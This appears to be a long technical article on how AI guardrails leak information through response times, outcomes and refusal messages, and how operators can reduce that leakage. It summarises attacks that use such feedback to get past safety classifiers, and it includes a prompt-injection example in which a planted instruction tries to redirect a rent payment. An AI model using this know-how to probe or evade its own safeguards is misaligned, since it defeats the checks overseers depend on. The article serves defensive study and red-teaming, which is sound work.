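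The information leaked about a secret is the initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains (Bultan, 2021, lecture *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*). Köpf and Basin express an adaptive adversary's remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of interactions. With n yes-or-no answers, an adversary can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, however well they choose their attempts. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely filter designs therefore takes at least ten answers, and usually more, because few tests split the remaining designs evenly.

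Tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to the guardrail. Suppose a guardrail blocks half of an agent's tasks, and the agent completes 65% of the rest, about the rate Wang and colleagues measured for safe tasks without a guardrail. If blocked tasks never succeed, a success means the guardrail allowed the task, but after a failure there is a 26% chance that it did. The outcome gives only 0.44 bits of information about the guardrail's verdict. If the agent also completes 20% of the blocked tasks by another route, this drops to 0.16 bits.

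### Why ten tasks do not reveal the failure rule

In the shopping experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 6 of 10 tasks when timed-out actions went ahead and 3 of 10 when the system blocked them. It seems an outsider could tell the two rules apart by counting successes.

Fisher's exact test shows whether the difference could easily be chance. It takes the total of nine successes in 20 tasks as given and asks how often a random division between the two groups would be at least this uneven. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 tasks succeed. In 31,060 of them the first group gets six or more successes, and in another 31,060 it gets three or fewer:

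p = (31,060 + 31,060) / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

A difference this large would appear more than a third of the time even if the rule had no effect. With ten tasks per group, 8 successes against 2 would be significant (p ≈ 0.02). If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 50 tasks under each rule.

An outsider usually has no second group to compare, because the service follows only one of the rules. Someone who knew both success rates in advance could infer the rule more reliably, since six successes in ten are about seven times as likely at a rate of 60% as at 30%. But the rates depend on the agent, the tasks and how often checks time out, which an outsider is unlikely to know.

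### Outcome and delay together

An outsider can learn whether the filter fails open or closed only from actions whose checks time out, and the delay helps identify those actions. Suppose the outsider can recognize a timeout, and 65% of allowed actions succeed. A fail-closed filter blocks every action whose check times out, so one success after a timeout would rule out that kind of filter. Three failures in a row after timeouts would be evidence that the filter fails closed, because they would happen only about 4% of the time if it failed open.

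An outsider can therefore learn more from three timeouts than from ten whole tasks. This assumes the outsider has identified the delay correctly, the failures are independent, and no action succeeded on a retry.

Delay and outcome also complement each other in showing where a request stopped. In the invented service with four stages, suppose a request is equally likely to end in one of three ways:

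| What happened | Outcome | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocked the prompt | Blocked | 0.3 s |
| The output check blocked the answer | Blocked | 6.6 s |
| The request passed every check | Answered | 6.6 s |

An outsider can't tell the first two cases apart from the outcome alone, or the last two from the response time alone. Each signal gives 0.92 bits, and together they give 1.58 bits, which is enough to identify all three cases. The total is less than twice 0.92 because the signals overlap. An outsider who gets an answer already knows that the request went through every stage.

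### Why graded feedback is worth more

If a guardrail blocks every attempt, an adversary who sees only a yes or no can't tell a near miss from a hopeless try. A score shows which attempt came closer, which gives the adversary a reason to prefer it.

Research on image classifiers gives an idea of the difference in effort. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) made small changes to images so that a classifier would give them a particular wrong label, and varied how much of the classifier's output the attacker could see.

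| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The attack took more than 200 times as many queries with no probabilities as with all of them. The researchers used a different method for each kind of feedback, so the ratio partly reflects how good each method was in 2018.

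Decision-based attacks, which use only the classifier's decision, now need far fewer queries than they once did. The first needed more than 100,000, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports that later methods reduced the number of queries by one to three orders of magnitude. In Debenedetti and colleagues' comparison, the median ranged from 328 to 9,731 queries. Those attacks had an easier goal than the ones in the table, because any wrong label counted as a success.

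These counts don't apply to a text guardrail, because changing a few words can alter what a request means, whereas an attacker can change an image slightly without a person noticing. The comparison does show that hiding scores makes an attack harder but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

### Response time as a score

Villa and colleagues argue that response time can serve as a "feedback reward function" for adaptive attacks because it roughly corresponds to the number of guardrails a request has passed. If one request were blocked after 0.3 seconds and another after 6.6, the adversary would know that the second had got further.

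This kind of score is coarse because it has only as many levels as the service has stopping points that an outsider can tell apart. DALL·E 3 had perhaps two or three. Within a single rule check or classifier, a near miss takes about as long as a hopeless attempt. Cascades are a partial exception because they send doubtful cases to a second, slower check.

A slower response doesn't always mean the adversary has made progress. A reasoning guardrail may spend a long time on a request and then block it at the first stage. Harmless prompts with long answers also take a long time, so an adversary who favored slow responses could end up with requests that no filter would block. An adversary who also considered the task outcome would rule out the harmless prompts but not the slow early blocks.

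### Whether timing has steered an attack

*Timing Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes how to make neural networks on embedded devices misclassify images, using only processing time as a guide. The method exploited a link between running time and the number of active nodes in the network, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*.

*The Adversarial Implications of Variable Time Inference* reports a similar result for YOLOv3, a program that detects objects in images. One of YOLOv3's processing steps takes a variable amount of time. An attack that exploited this variation produced better altered images than one that saw only the detector's decisions.

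In both cases, the running time depended directly on the computation the attacker wanted to influence. But a guardrail's running time often has little to do with how close a request came to being allowed, and outsiders see it only as part of a total response time that includes time spent in queues and in the main model.

No published study appears to have used response times to steer an attack past a hidden guardrail. Villa and colleagues propose the idea but report no attack steered by timing alone. The attacks they tested exploited gaps in how the image system handled language.

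The inputs that Zhou and colleagues prepared offline also worked on eight other models, where they increased token counts by 13 to 63 times. An attacker could use latency, timeouts and task success to confirm such an effect on a live system, but the study did not use these signals to guide its search.

Knowing which part of a system blocked a request can be valuable to an attacker. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a system with an input filter, a model and an output filter. Their attack succeeded on 71% of a set of requests about catastrophic misuse when they could see which part had blocked each failed attempt, and on 33% when they prepared it on a different system and then transferred it.

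McKenzie and colleagues call knowing which layer blocked a request critical to the attack, but the difference of 38 percentage points probably overstates the value of that knowledge, because the transferred attack also had to work on a system it was not prepared for. The test system directly reported which layer it was, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have inferred this from timing.

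An adversary may not need graded feedback. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack whose only feedback was whether the classifier had blocked each query. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, the attack succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after about 660,000 queries, costing $330, and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 after about 800,000, costing $210.

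That is strong evidence that one bit per query can guide an attack on a commercial guardrail whose workings are hidden. It doesn't show whether timing would have reduced the number of queries. Timing would probably help most against a series of filters, where it could show that an attempt had passed one filter and reached the next.

Timing could also be useful to someone who can't see the outcome. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) tested whether one customer could tell from timing if a model had refused another customer's request on the same machine. Balanced accuracy was 0.955 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where 0.5 is chance. The method was unreliable for Llama-3.1-8B and didn't work for Mistral-7B, which answered prohibited prompts at full length instead of refusing briefly. These were the models' own refusals, so the result is weak evidence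 of how well the method would detect guardrail blocks.

### Copying a guardrail's decisions

An adversary without a suitable substitute guardrail could try to train one to imitate the target. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, training a small language model on feedback from each service's visible responses rather than its response times. A written response can contain far more information than a response time, because it may show what the service rejected and what it would discuss.

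The copies matched the services' rules at a rate above 0.92, for less than $85 in API fees. The researchers measured this with multiple-choice questions about values, covering nine areas of philosophy and ethics, so the result doesn't show that a copy would block the same prompts.

Their other results suggest the copies were much more permissive. LlamaGuard gave responses to jailbreak prompts an average harm score of 0.025 when they came from ChatGPT and 0.201 when they came from ChatGPT's copy. When tested on telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, the copies missed 15% to 27% of the harmful ones. The services' responses also reflect the main model's own refusals, so a copy may learn those along with the guardrail's decisions.

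Even an imperfect copy of the filter could be useful to an adversary, who could study it offline without the provider noticing. Building the copy still requires many queries to the real service, and whatever the adversary finds offline has to work on the original too.

### Limits on what an adversary can do

The fees in these studies are low, but time can be a bigger obstacle. Sending 660,000 requests one after another would take a little over two days at 0.3 seconds each and about 50 days at 6.6 seconds each. An adversary could send many at once, but the extra load might disturb the timings. To distinguish small timing differences from noise, the adversary would have to repeat each prompt many times, which would take even longer.

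Blocked requests also carry a risk that allowed ones don't. Debenedetti and colleagues express the cost of an attack as:

total cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × cost of a flag

A service can slow down or ban an account after flagging its queries. In one comparison of decision-based attacks, at least half of each attack's queries were flagged. One attack needed a median of 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. If the service banned each account after ten flags, the attacker would need 96 accounts.

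Debenedetti and colleagues designed attack variants that drew 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags, although some needed far more queries in total. They also note that attackers can buy more accounts. Bans therefore make an attack more expensive but don't set a firm limit on it.

Davies and colleagues developed and ran their attack on accounts that were exempt from bans. UK AISI expects that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. Flagging even 1% of the 660,000 queries would have produced 6,600 flags. Using timing would not avoid this problem, because an attacker has to get requests blocked to learn where they stopped.

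Sending many related requests can also expose an adversary. *Mirage* (2026) argues this about attacks on shared caches, where each probe reveals at most a few bits and the attacker must send a series of requests that no ordinary user would.

The guardrail may also change during an attack. Villa and colleagues describe guardrails as frequently updated and sometimes inconsistent, so an adversary may see a different verdict or response time without having made progress. After UK AISI shared its results with Anthropic and OpenAI, both developed specific defenses. The attack also required considerable skill, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help.

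Getting past a filter doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. DALL·E 3 accepted 33 of the English prompts that Villa and colleagues had designed to cause trouble, but its language model rewrote them first, which reduced their harm scores on OpenAI's Moderation API by a median of 84%. An adversary who counted all 33 as successes would have overestimated how much harmful content they could get.

The text that gets a request past a filter can also make the model's answer less useful. McKenzie and colleagues' attack did worse than a conventional one against a model with no filters. After the attack on Anthropic's classifiers, answers to harmful questions scored an average of 25.5% on a test for specific technical details. Further prompting raised the average to 68%, so a weak first answer did not reliably show that the remaining safeguards had held.

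## Reducing the leak and its costs

Most ways of giving an adversary less feedback have drawbacks. Users may wait longer or get a less helpful refusal, and the operator may pay for computation it could have skipped. Some defenses also create new signals that an adversary can use.

### Random delay

The simplest defense against timing is to add a random delay to each rejection. In the invented service with four stages, the classifier blocks prompts after 0.3 seconds and the output check blocks answers after 6.6 seconds. Suppose the operator adds a random delay of between 0 and 10 seconds to every rejection. By the sample-size formula, an outsider would still need only about four requests per group to tell early blocks from late ones. Detecting a 50 ms difference, however, would take about 52,600 requests per group, compared with 251 without the delay.

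Those figures assume that the outsider compares averages. Villa and colleagues point out that minimum times also reveal the stages, because adding a random delay can't make a late rejection arrive any sooner. If nothing else varied, the fastest of 1,000 rejections would include only about 10 ms of added delay on average, so the outsider could detect the 50 ms difference with far fewer than 52,600 requests. The operator could give each prompt its own fixed delay, so that repeating a prompt reveals nothing new, but the delays would still average out over many different prompts.

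Hiding a large difference in response times takes very long delays. If the added delays follow an exponential distribution, where short delays are common and long ones rare, the average delay must be about 9.5 times the difference to limit an outsider's guess about a single rejection to 55% accuracy. For the 6.3-second gap in the invented service, the average delay would be about a minute.

Sun and Xiao found similar ratios for shared prompt caches. When an outsider combined the timings of up to 16 requests, the average delay had to reach 9 to 16 times the timing difference to reduce the outsider's accuracy to 55%. With the normally distributed noise that earlier work had proposed (standard deviation 20 ms), the outsider was still right about 99% of the time for cached texts of 1,024 tokens or more.

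### Matching the times of successful requests

Villa and colleagues propose a more careful delay. When a filter rejects a request, the service draws a random time from the distribution of response times for successful requests and holds the rejection until that much time has passed. The outsider still sees a rejection, but its timing should no longer show which filter was responsible.

To check whether this was feasible, the researchers fitted standard curves, including log-normal and gamma curves, to the recorded times of successful responses. In a log-normal curve, the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. A gamma curve can arise from adding up several random waiting times. The researchers think this suits DALL·E 3 because the system rewrites the prompt and then draws the image. They measured the fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

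| System | Best curve | Largest gap between curve and data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | Log-normal | 6.3 percentage points | 0.894 |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | Gamma | 4.5 percentage points | 0.190 |
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | Gamma | 6.3 percentage points | 0.108 |

A high p-value means only that the test found no clear mismatch. The gaps for DALL·E 2 and ChatGPT are almost the same size, so their very different p-values must come from different sample sizes. By the usual formula, the gaps and p-values imply about 85 measurements for DALL·E 2 and 370 for ChatGPT. With more data, any of these curves might fail the test. An operator doesn't need a curve, because it can draw times from its own log of recent successful requests.

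Late rejections are a bigger problem. If the output check rejects an image after 13 seconds and the service draws a time of 11 seconds, it can't send the rejection on time. Suppose successful requests take 12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and late rejections are ready after times with the same average and spread. For half of the late rejections, the service will then draw a time that has already passed. If it sends those at once and holds the others until their drawn times, late rejections will arrive about 1.1 seconds later than successes on average. An outsider could detect that difference with about 42 requests per group, so the defense would have created a leak where there was none.

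The operator can fix this by delaying only the early rejections. A request that the output check blocks has already taken about as long as a successful one, so the service can send that rejection immediately.

The distribution also has to suit the request and the current load. If someone asks a chatbot for a one-word answer and gets a refusal after six seconds, they can tell that no ordinary answer would have taken so long. Successful responses also slow down at busy times, but delays drawn from last week's log do not. *Mirage*, a defense for prompt caches, avoids this second problem by setting its delays from the current response times of requests that miss the cache.

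Matching adds about 6.3 seconds to an early rejection in the invented service. Most of the people waiting may be honest users whom the filter blocked by mistake. The service also has to keep more connections open. If the classifier blocks 100 prompts a second, about 30 connections for blocked prompts are open at any moment without the delay, and about 660 with it. A waiting connection uses little computing power, but an attacker could use up the connections by sending many prompts that they expect the filter to block.

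Even perfect matching might leave a trace in the timing of other requests. Sun and Xiao found that a cache hit speeds up the requests queued behind it. A prompt blocked early could have the same effect, since it leaves the generator free for the next one. Nobody appears to have measured this for guardrails.

### Releasing responses at fixed times

Köpf and Dürmuth proposed a different approach, bucketing, in 2009. The service sends responses only at set times after a request arrives, and holds any response that is ready sooner until the next one. With k possible release times, the timing of one response can carry at most log₂(k) bits, so eight release times allow at most three bits and a single release time allows none.

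The timing of the releases matters most in practice. In the invented service, releases every 2 seconds would send early blocks at 2 seconds and late ones at 8, so the outsider could still tell them apart. Releases every 7 seconds would send everything at 7. But if the generator slowed by half a second on a busy day, late blocks and accepted answers would miss the 7-second release and wait until 14, and the outsider could again tell them from early blocks.

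Releasing responses only at fixed times can even magnify a small difference. If releases happen every 2 seconds, a response ready at 3.96 seconds goes out at 4 seconds and one ready at 4.05 goes out at 6, so a 90 ms gap becomes 2 seconds.

Real systems also release responses a little late. In *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior*, Dantas, Gay and colleagues built two versions of bucketing for Java programs. Neither could release results exactly on schedule, so an observer saw a spread of times instead of a few sharp ones. Bucketing still reduced the information that timing could carry by 84% in one version and 78% in the other. When a response missed the last release time, the researchers chose to send it. Sending such a response immediately reveals more, but dropping it may be unacceptable to users.

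They also give a bound on what an adversary can learn from n measurements with k release times:

log₂ of the number of ways to choose n items from n + k − 1

With three release times and 153 measurements, the formula gives a limit of only 14 bits, because it counts how many responses arrived at each time and ignores their order. That suits encryption software that scrambles each input before processing it, since the adversary can't link a response time to a particular input. Someone probing a guardrail chooses each prompt and sees how long its response took, so the looser limit of n × log₂(k) applies, which is about 242 bits for the same measurements.

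Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) showed in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* that an operator can keep the total leak below a chosen limit by delaying outputs, though stricter limits reduce performance more. In a later version for web services, the system uses only public information to predict how long each type of request will take, and holds the response until then. If the response isn't ready on time, the system switches to a slower schedule. Each switch leaks some information, so the system is designed to switch rarely.

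In *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, Zhang, Askarov and Myers tested this version on a web page that sent 49 requests. The page took about 30% longer to load, and the bound on the leak was under 850 bits for 100,000 requests. When the system treated every request to the same site as one type, the page took almost three times as long to load.

The limit of 850 bits is less than a hundredth of a bit per request, but it could still let the whole secret leak, because the secret here may be small. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,000 filter designs, and one bit is enough to reveal whether a service has an output filter. Sun and Xiao make the same objection for caches, where a limit on the total leak doesn't show whether a particular bit is safe.

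### Running the checks in parallel

A service can also hide an early block by running every step anyway. The invented service could run its classifier in parallel with the generator and reply only after the generator and the output check finish. Early blocks, late blocks and accepted answers would then all arrive after 6.51 seconds. The operator wouldn't need to fit a distribution, and rejections would slow down with everything else at busy times.

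This method requires more computation. If the classifier blocks 10% of prompts, the generator has to process 100 prompts for every 90 it processed before, or 11% more. An agent's guardrail can't use this method for the action itself, because the agent must not, for example, make a payment before the guardrail has approved it.

For text, sending the blocked message only when the hidden answer is complete can also reveal whether the model itself would have helped. A refusal takes perhaps ten tokens and a compliant answer takes hundreds, so the message arrives sooner if the model would have refused. The operator would have to add a delay to hide this difference.

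The table compares the defenses in the invented service, assuming the classifier blocks 100 prompts a second.

| Defense | Early block arrives | Accepted answer arrives | Connections held by early blocks | Generator runs for blocked prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 s | 6.6 s | 30 | No |
| Random delay of 0–10 s on rejections | 0.3–10.3 s | 6.6 s | 530 | No |
| Matching successful times | About 6.6 s | 6.6 s | 660 | No |
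| Release every 7 s | 7 s | 7 s | 700 | No |
| Classifier beside a generator that always finishes | 6.51 s | 6.51 s | 651 | Yes |

Every defense that hides an early block well makes blocked users wait about as long as everyone else, and this is hard to avoid. Sun and Xiao prove that in shared caches, any benefit a customer can observe is also a signal, so if nothing leaks, only the provider saves anything. An early exit involves much the same trade-off. The operator can save the generator's time and hide where the block occurred, but it can't also give the user a faster reply.

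### Streamed answers

Streaming makes these defenses harder to use because a normal answer starts to appear within about a second. A refusal that arrives after six seconds of silence is easy to tell from a normal answer, even if the total time matches. The operator can hold back all text until every check is done, which gives up the main advantage of streaming, or stream the text and accept that the outsider will see where it stopped.

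Some services already obscure their streams, but mainly from eavesdroppers. McDonald and Bar Or note that Google, Anthropic and Alibaba send tokens in batches, probably for reasons other than security. In their simulations, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk that someone watching the network could identify the topic. At 20 ms per token, a batch of five blurs the timing by about a tenth of a second, which would do little to hide a gap of several seconds.

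Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes adding a field of random length to each streamed message so that an eavesdropper can't work out word lengths from packet sizes. Customers receive the messages decrypted and can ignore the extra field. The padding doesn't change when messages arrive, so it doesn't hinder someone timing their own requests.

### Remembering past rejections

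Villa and colleagues also suggest a rejection cache, a list of prompts the service has rejected. The service checks this list before running any other filter and blocks repeats immediately. Each entry expires after a set time, so a mistaken block doesn't last forever.

The cache stops an outsider from timing the same prompt repeatedly to average out the noise. It also helps when the filter's verdicts are inconsistent. If a filter blocks a harmful prompt 80% of the time, someone who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. With the cache, they get one try until the entry expires. Looking up a prompt takes almost no computing power, and repeated prompts skip the later stages.

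But repeats become faster, which creates a new signal. Suppose the output check blocks an answer after 6.6 seconds and the cache blocks the repeat after 0.2. Subtracting one time from the other removes the network delay and shows how much work the service did the first time. If the classifier had blocked the first request, the difference would be only about 0.1 seconds. An outsider can also learn how long cache entries last by seeing when a repeat becomes slow again. To prevent both leaks, the operator has to delay cached rejections as well, which brings back the waiting time.

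*CacheSolidarity* (2026), which describes a defense for shared prompt caches, reports that the speed difference from a prompt cache disappears under heavy load because queues and batching dominate the response time. Heavy load might not hide a rejection cache as effectively, and could even widen the timing gap, because a cached rejection skips the queue for the generator.

The cache also needs a rule for what counts as the same prompt. If it requires an exact match, a user can avoid it by changing one character. If it accepts similar prompts, it will block some harmless ones that resemble a rejected prompt, and a user who rewords a request after a mistaken block may get blocked again.

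A cache shared between customers can leak their prompts. If a customer sends an unusual prompt for the first time and the response arrives as fast as a cached one, someone else has probably sent that prompt recently. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), another paper led by Debenedetti, describes the same problem in attack detectors that compare each query with everyone's earlier queries. Storing each user's queries separately protects their privacy, but an adversary can then get a clean history by switching to another account.

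The paper also shows that a filter's verdicts can reveal stored data. The researchers simulated a filter that stops a language model from repeating its training data, and added 1,000 private encryption keys to the filter's list. They recovered about 90% of the keys by observing which outputs the filter blocked, using around 340,000 queries per key. A rejection cache reveals less per query because it stores whole prompts, which an outsider would have to guess in full. Still, an operator should assume that people can test whether a particular prompt is in the cache.

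Defenses against this kind of leak can also cause it. *CacheSolidarity* flags stored text when a second customer reuses it, and limits later reuse. Sun and Xiao found that the flags showed with about 99% accuracy whether another customer had used a text.

### Making refusals look alike

Timing defenses achieve little if the reply itself reveals the filter. HTTP signals alone revealed the guardrail in two-thirds of Hackett and Garraghan's configurations, so an operator should give every refusal the same status code, headers, structure and wording. Villa and colleagues recommend sending the user's software only the information it needs to work, which would have prevented the ChatGPT leak they found.

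Usage figures need the same treatment. A reply that reports zero tokens used shows the model never ran. To hide this, an operator would have to report, and perhaps charge for, tokens the model never produced, and customers could fairly object. The operator could instead charge a flat fee for every refusal.

Villa and colleagues also suggest that image services remove the rewritten prompt from the reply, and from the chat model's memory once the image is finished, so that nobody can persuade the model to reveal it. Users who want to adjust an image would lose a useful starting point, although the service could restore the prompt when they ask for a variation. A second suggestion is to use the same guardrails for old and new models, so that comparing their verdicts reveals less. This would also bring older models up to date, but a gap in the shared guardrails would affect every model.

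If a service returns the same message for a policy block, a rate limit and a broken server, developers can't tell whether their application should retry, ask the user to rephrase or report a fault. The service can record the real reason in a log that the developer can read but the end user can't. This works only if the developer isn't the person probing the service.

Uniform wording also leaves the filter's verdict visible. Yao and colleagues showed that someone can train an approximate copy of a guardrail from a service's visible responses.

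### Detecting probes

An operator can also look for people who are testing the guardrail. Villa and colleagues suggest two signs that would be stronger together: a series of unusually similar requests, and verdicts that switch back and forth between blocked and allowed.

Many honest customers fit that description. A designer may adjust one image prompt twenty times, someone may reword a request after a mistaken block, and a developer may run the same test prompts after every software update. Because few customers are probing, even an accurate detector would mostly flag honest ones. Suppose 100 of a million customers are probing, and the detector catches 95% of them while flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 95 probing customers and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct. An operator could reasonably use such a flag to add delays or select accounts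 for review, but not to ban customers automatically.

Adversaries can also spread their requests across accounts. A timing comparison with two groups of 250 requests needs 500 in total, which 25 accounts could supply by sending 20 each. Villa and colleagues warn that a well-funded attacker can easily switch accounts and network addresses. Linking accounts by the similarity of their prompts would help detect this, but it requires the kind of shared memory that can expose other users.

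Sun and Xiao describe a more basic limit. If some honest customers send traffic with the same pattern as an attack, such as batches of long documents that each need a one-word answer, an adversary can imitate them. A detector that uses timing, length and account details, but not content, must flag those customers as often as it flags the adversary.

Detection works better when the adversary needs more requests. Someone measuring a six-second gap may finish after ten requests, before any detector has enough evidence. An attack like the one by Davies and colleagues, with hundreds of thousands of queries and many blocks, is far easier to notice.

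### The case for and against secrecy

Operators have good reasons to keep private how a guardrail works and why it blocks each request. An adversary who knows the rule can aim for its exceptions. Secrecy also forces adversaries to test attacks on the live service, where they risk losing accounts, instead of offline.

That secrecy hurts ordinary users. Someone whose harmless request resembles a harmful one learns only that the service won't help, and may not know whether to rephrase, appeal or give up. Zhang, Guan and colleagues tested harmless prompts that looked suspicious and showed that such mistaken refusals can be common.

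Auditors who can't tell which component produced each refusal could approve a guardrail that contributes nothing. The text-only guardrail in the same study, for example, contributed nothing when harmful requests arrived as images.

Villa and colleagues argue that OpenAI's reliance on secret internal filters was a significant limitation. They say this secrecy keeps security researchers from giving substantial feedback, and they want companies to adopt shared guardrails that the wider safety community has rigorously evaluated. Small companies could then use filters they couldn't have built themselves.

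Their argument supports open evaluation more strongly than releasing every detail. Outsiders can often work out a guardrail's general categories, as Hackett and Garraghan did, so hiding those brings little benefit. The exact model and thresholds are more useful to an attacker. An operator could publish its policy and error rates, let auditors see which component blocked each test request, and keep the model and thresholds private. It would still have to decide what to tell a user whose request the guardrail has blocked.

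### What a refusal can safely explain

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies this question for agents. In its main setting, a guardrail checks each action, and an attacker uses every refusal to plan the next attempt. The attacker can change the user's message and the tool results returned to the agent, but the guardrail receives the user's original request through a protected route.

They give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice really does raise the rent by €100, but an attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a different account. In each case, the guardrail blocks the payment to the new account:

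- With a fixed refusal, the agent gives up on the rent increase as well.
- With an explanation that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record and the attacker forges one.
- With FORK's message, the agent learns the details of the previous rent payment, and that the user asked to change the amount but not the recipient. It corrects the payment, and the attacker learns of no condition that a forgery could meet.

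FORK trains its guardrail against an attacker that also improves. After each round, a language model reviews what went wrong and edits a library of written advice on what to block and what to say. The guardrail's underlying model doesn't change. The main test without a rogue user has 474 scenarios, with five attempts at each. The table shows results for one combination of agent and guardrail model.

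| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack | User's tasks completed with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed refusal, no learned advice | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanation, no learned advice | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

The untrained guardrail was already instructed not to reveal how it detected attacks, but its explanations still raised attack success by 9 points while raising users' task completion under attack by only 1.5 points. FORK brought attack success back to about the level of a fixed refusal and raised task completion by nearly 10 points.

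That comparison changes both the decisions and the messages. A separate test with a stronger guardrail model kept FORK's learned decisions and changed only the message. Under attack, the agent completed 60.1% of the user's tasks with a fixed refusal and 86.1% with FORK's messages. Attack success was almost the same, at 22.6% and 22.1% respectively. This is the study's best evidence that a refusal can help the user without helping the attacker.

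The useful messages mostly point to something the user has already said or can check, and leave out the rule that triggered the block. FORK's guardrail also avoids suggesting a fix that an attacker could fake just by making a claim. If the guardrail has a confidential list of approved destinations, for example, it may report that the requested destination isn't on it. It shouldn't reveal whether other destinations are, because someone could reconstruct the list from enough answers.

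These results apply best to agents working for a known user. On a public chat service, the person reading the explanation may be the adversary, and the guardrail has no separate, trusted request to refer to. Man and colleagues tested malicious users, but only with harmful requests, so those tests don't show how much an explanation would have helped honest people. They also trained each version only once, and they warn that an attacker who prepared offline against the finished guardrail might find other weaknesses.

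### A leakage test for operators

An operator can measure its own leak far more easily than an outsider can, because its logs record which component handled each request. To measure the leak, the operator compares groups of requests that should look the same from outside.

| Groups to compare | What a difference could reveal |
|---|---|
| Blocks before generation and blocks after it | Where each filter sits |
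| Guardrail blocks and the model's own refusals | Which refusals come from the guardrail |
| First rejections and repeated ones | A rejection cache |
| Repeats from the same account and from a new one | Memory shared between customers |

The operator first has to decide how large a difference matters. This choice can determine the result. In tests by Dunsche and colleagues, a known leak of about 20 processor cycles in an encryption program counted as significant under a strict threshold and as negligible under a lenient one. For a guardrail, the sample-size formula gives a reasonable starting point. If response times have a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds and an outsider could realistically send 10,000 requests per group, they could detect a difference of about 20 ms, so the threshold should be no higher than that.

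Next, the operator sends test requests from outside its own network, through an ordinary account, in random order. It should record response times and everything else a customer can see, including status codes, headers, message sizes, usage figures and charges. Some of the tests should run at quiet hours, when less noise hides a difference. The tests should also include prompts that normally get short answers, since a delay based on the average request may stand out there.

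Dunsche and colleagues' statistical method suits the timing data because it allows for correlated measurements. The operator also sets an acceptable false-alarm rate, and a difference exactly at the threshold triggers an alarm no more often than that, given a reasonable number of measurements. A small first batch helps estimate how many measurements are needed, but the operator should collect several times the estimate, since it can be far too low.

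A test with too few measurements rarely finds a leak, so finding none isn't enough to pass. To check that the test is sensitive enough, the operator can add a delay of 40 ms, twice the threshold, to one group and see whether the test detects it. The operator can also split a single group in half at random and compare the halves. A difference between them would point to a fault in the test.

An outsider can combine signals, so the operator should test them together too. It can train a simple classifier on the labeled test data to guess where each request stopped, then measure the classifier's accuracy on new prompts. With equal numbers of early and late blocks, accuracy near 50% means this classifier does no better than chance. If accuracy is higher, the operator should check which signals the classifier used, starting with the timing of late rejections. If they arrive about a second later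 than comparable successes, the service is probably delaying requests that had already taken long enough.
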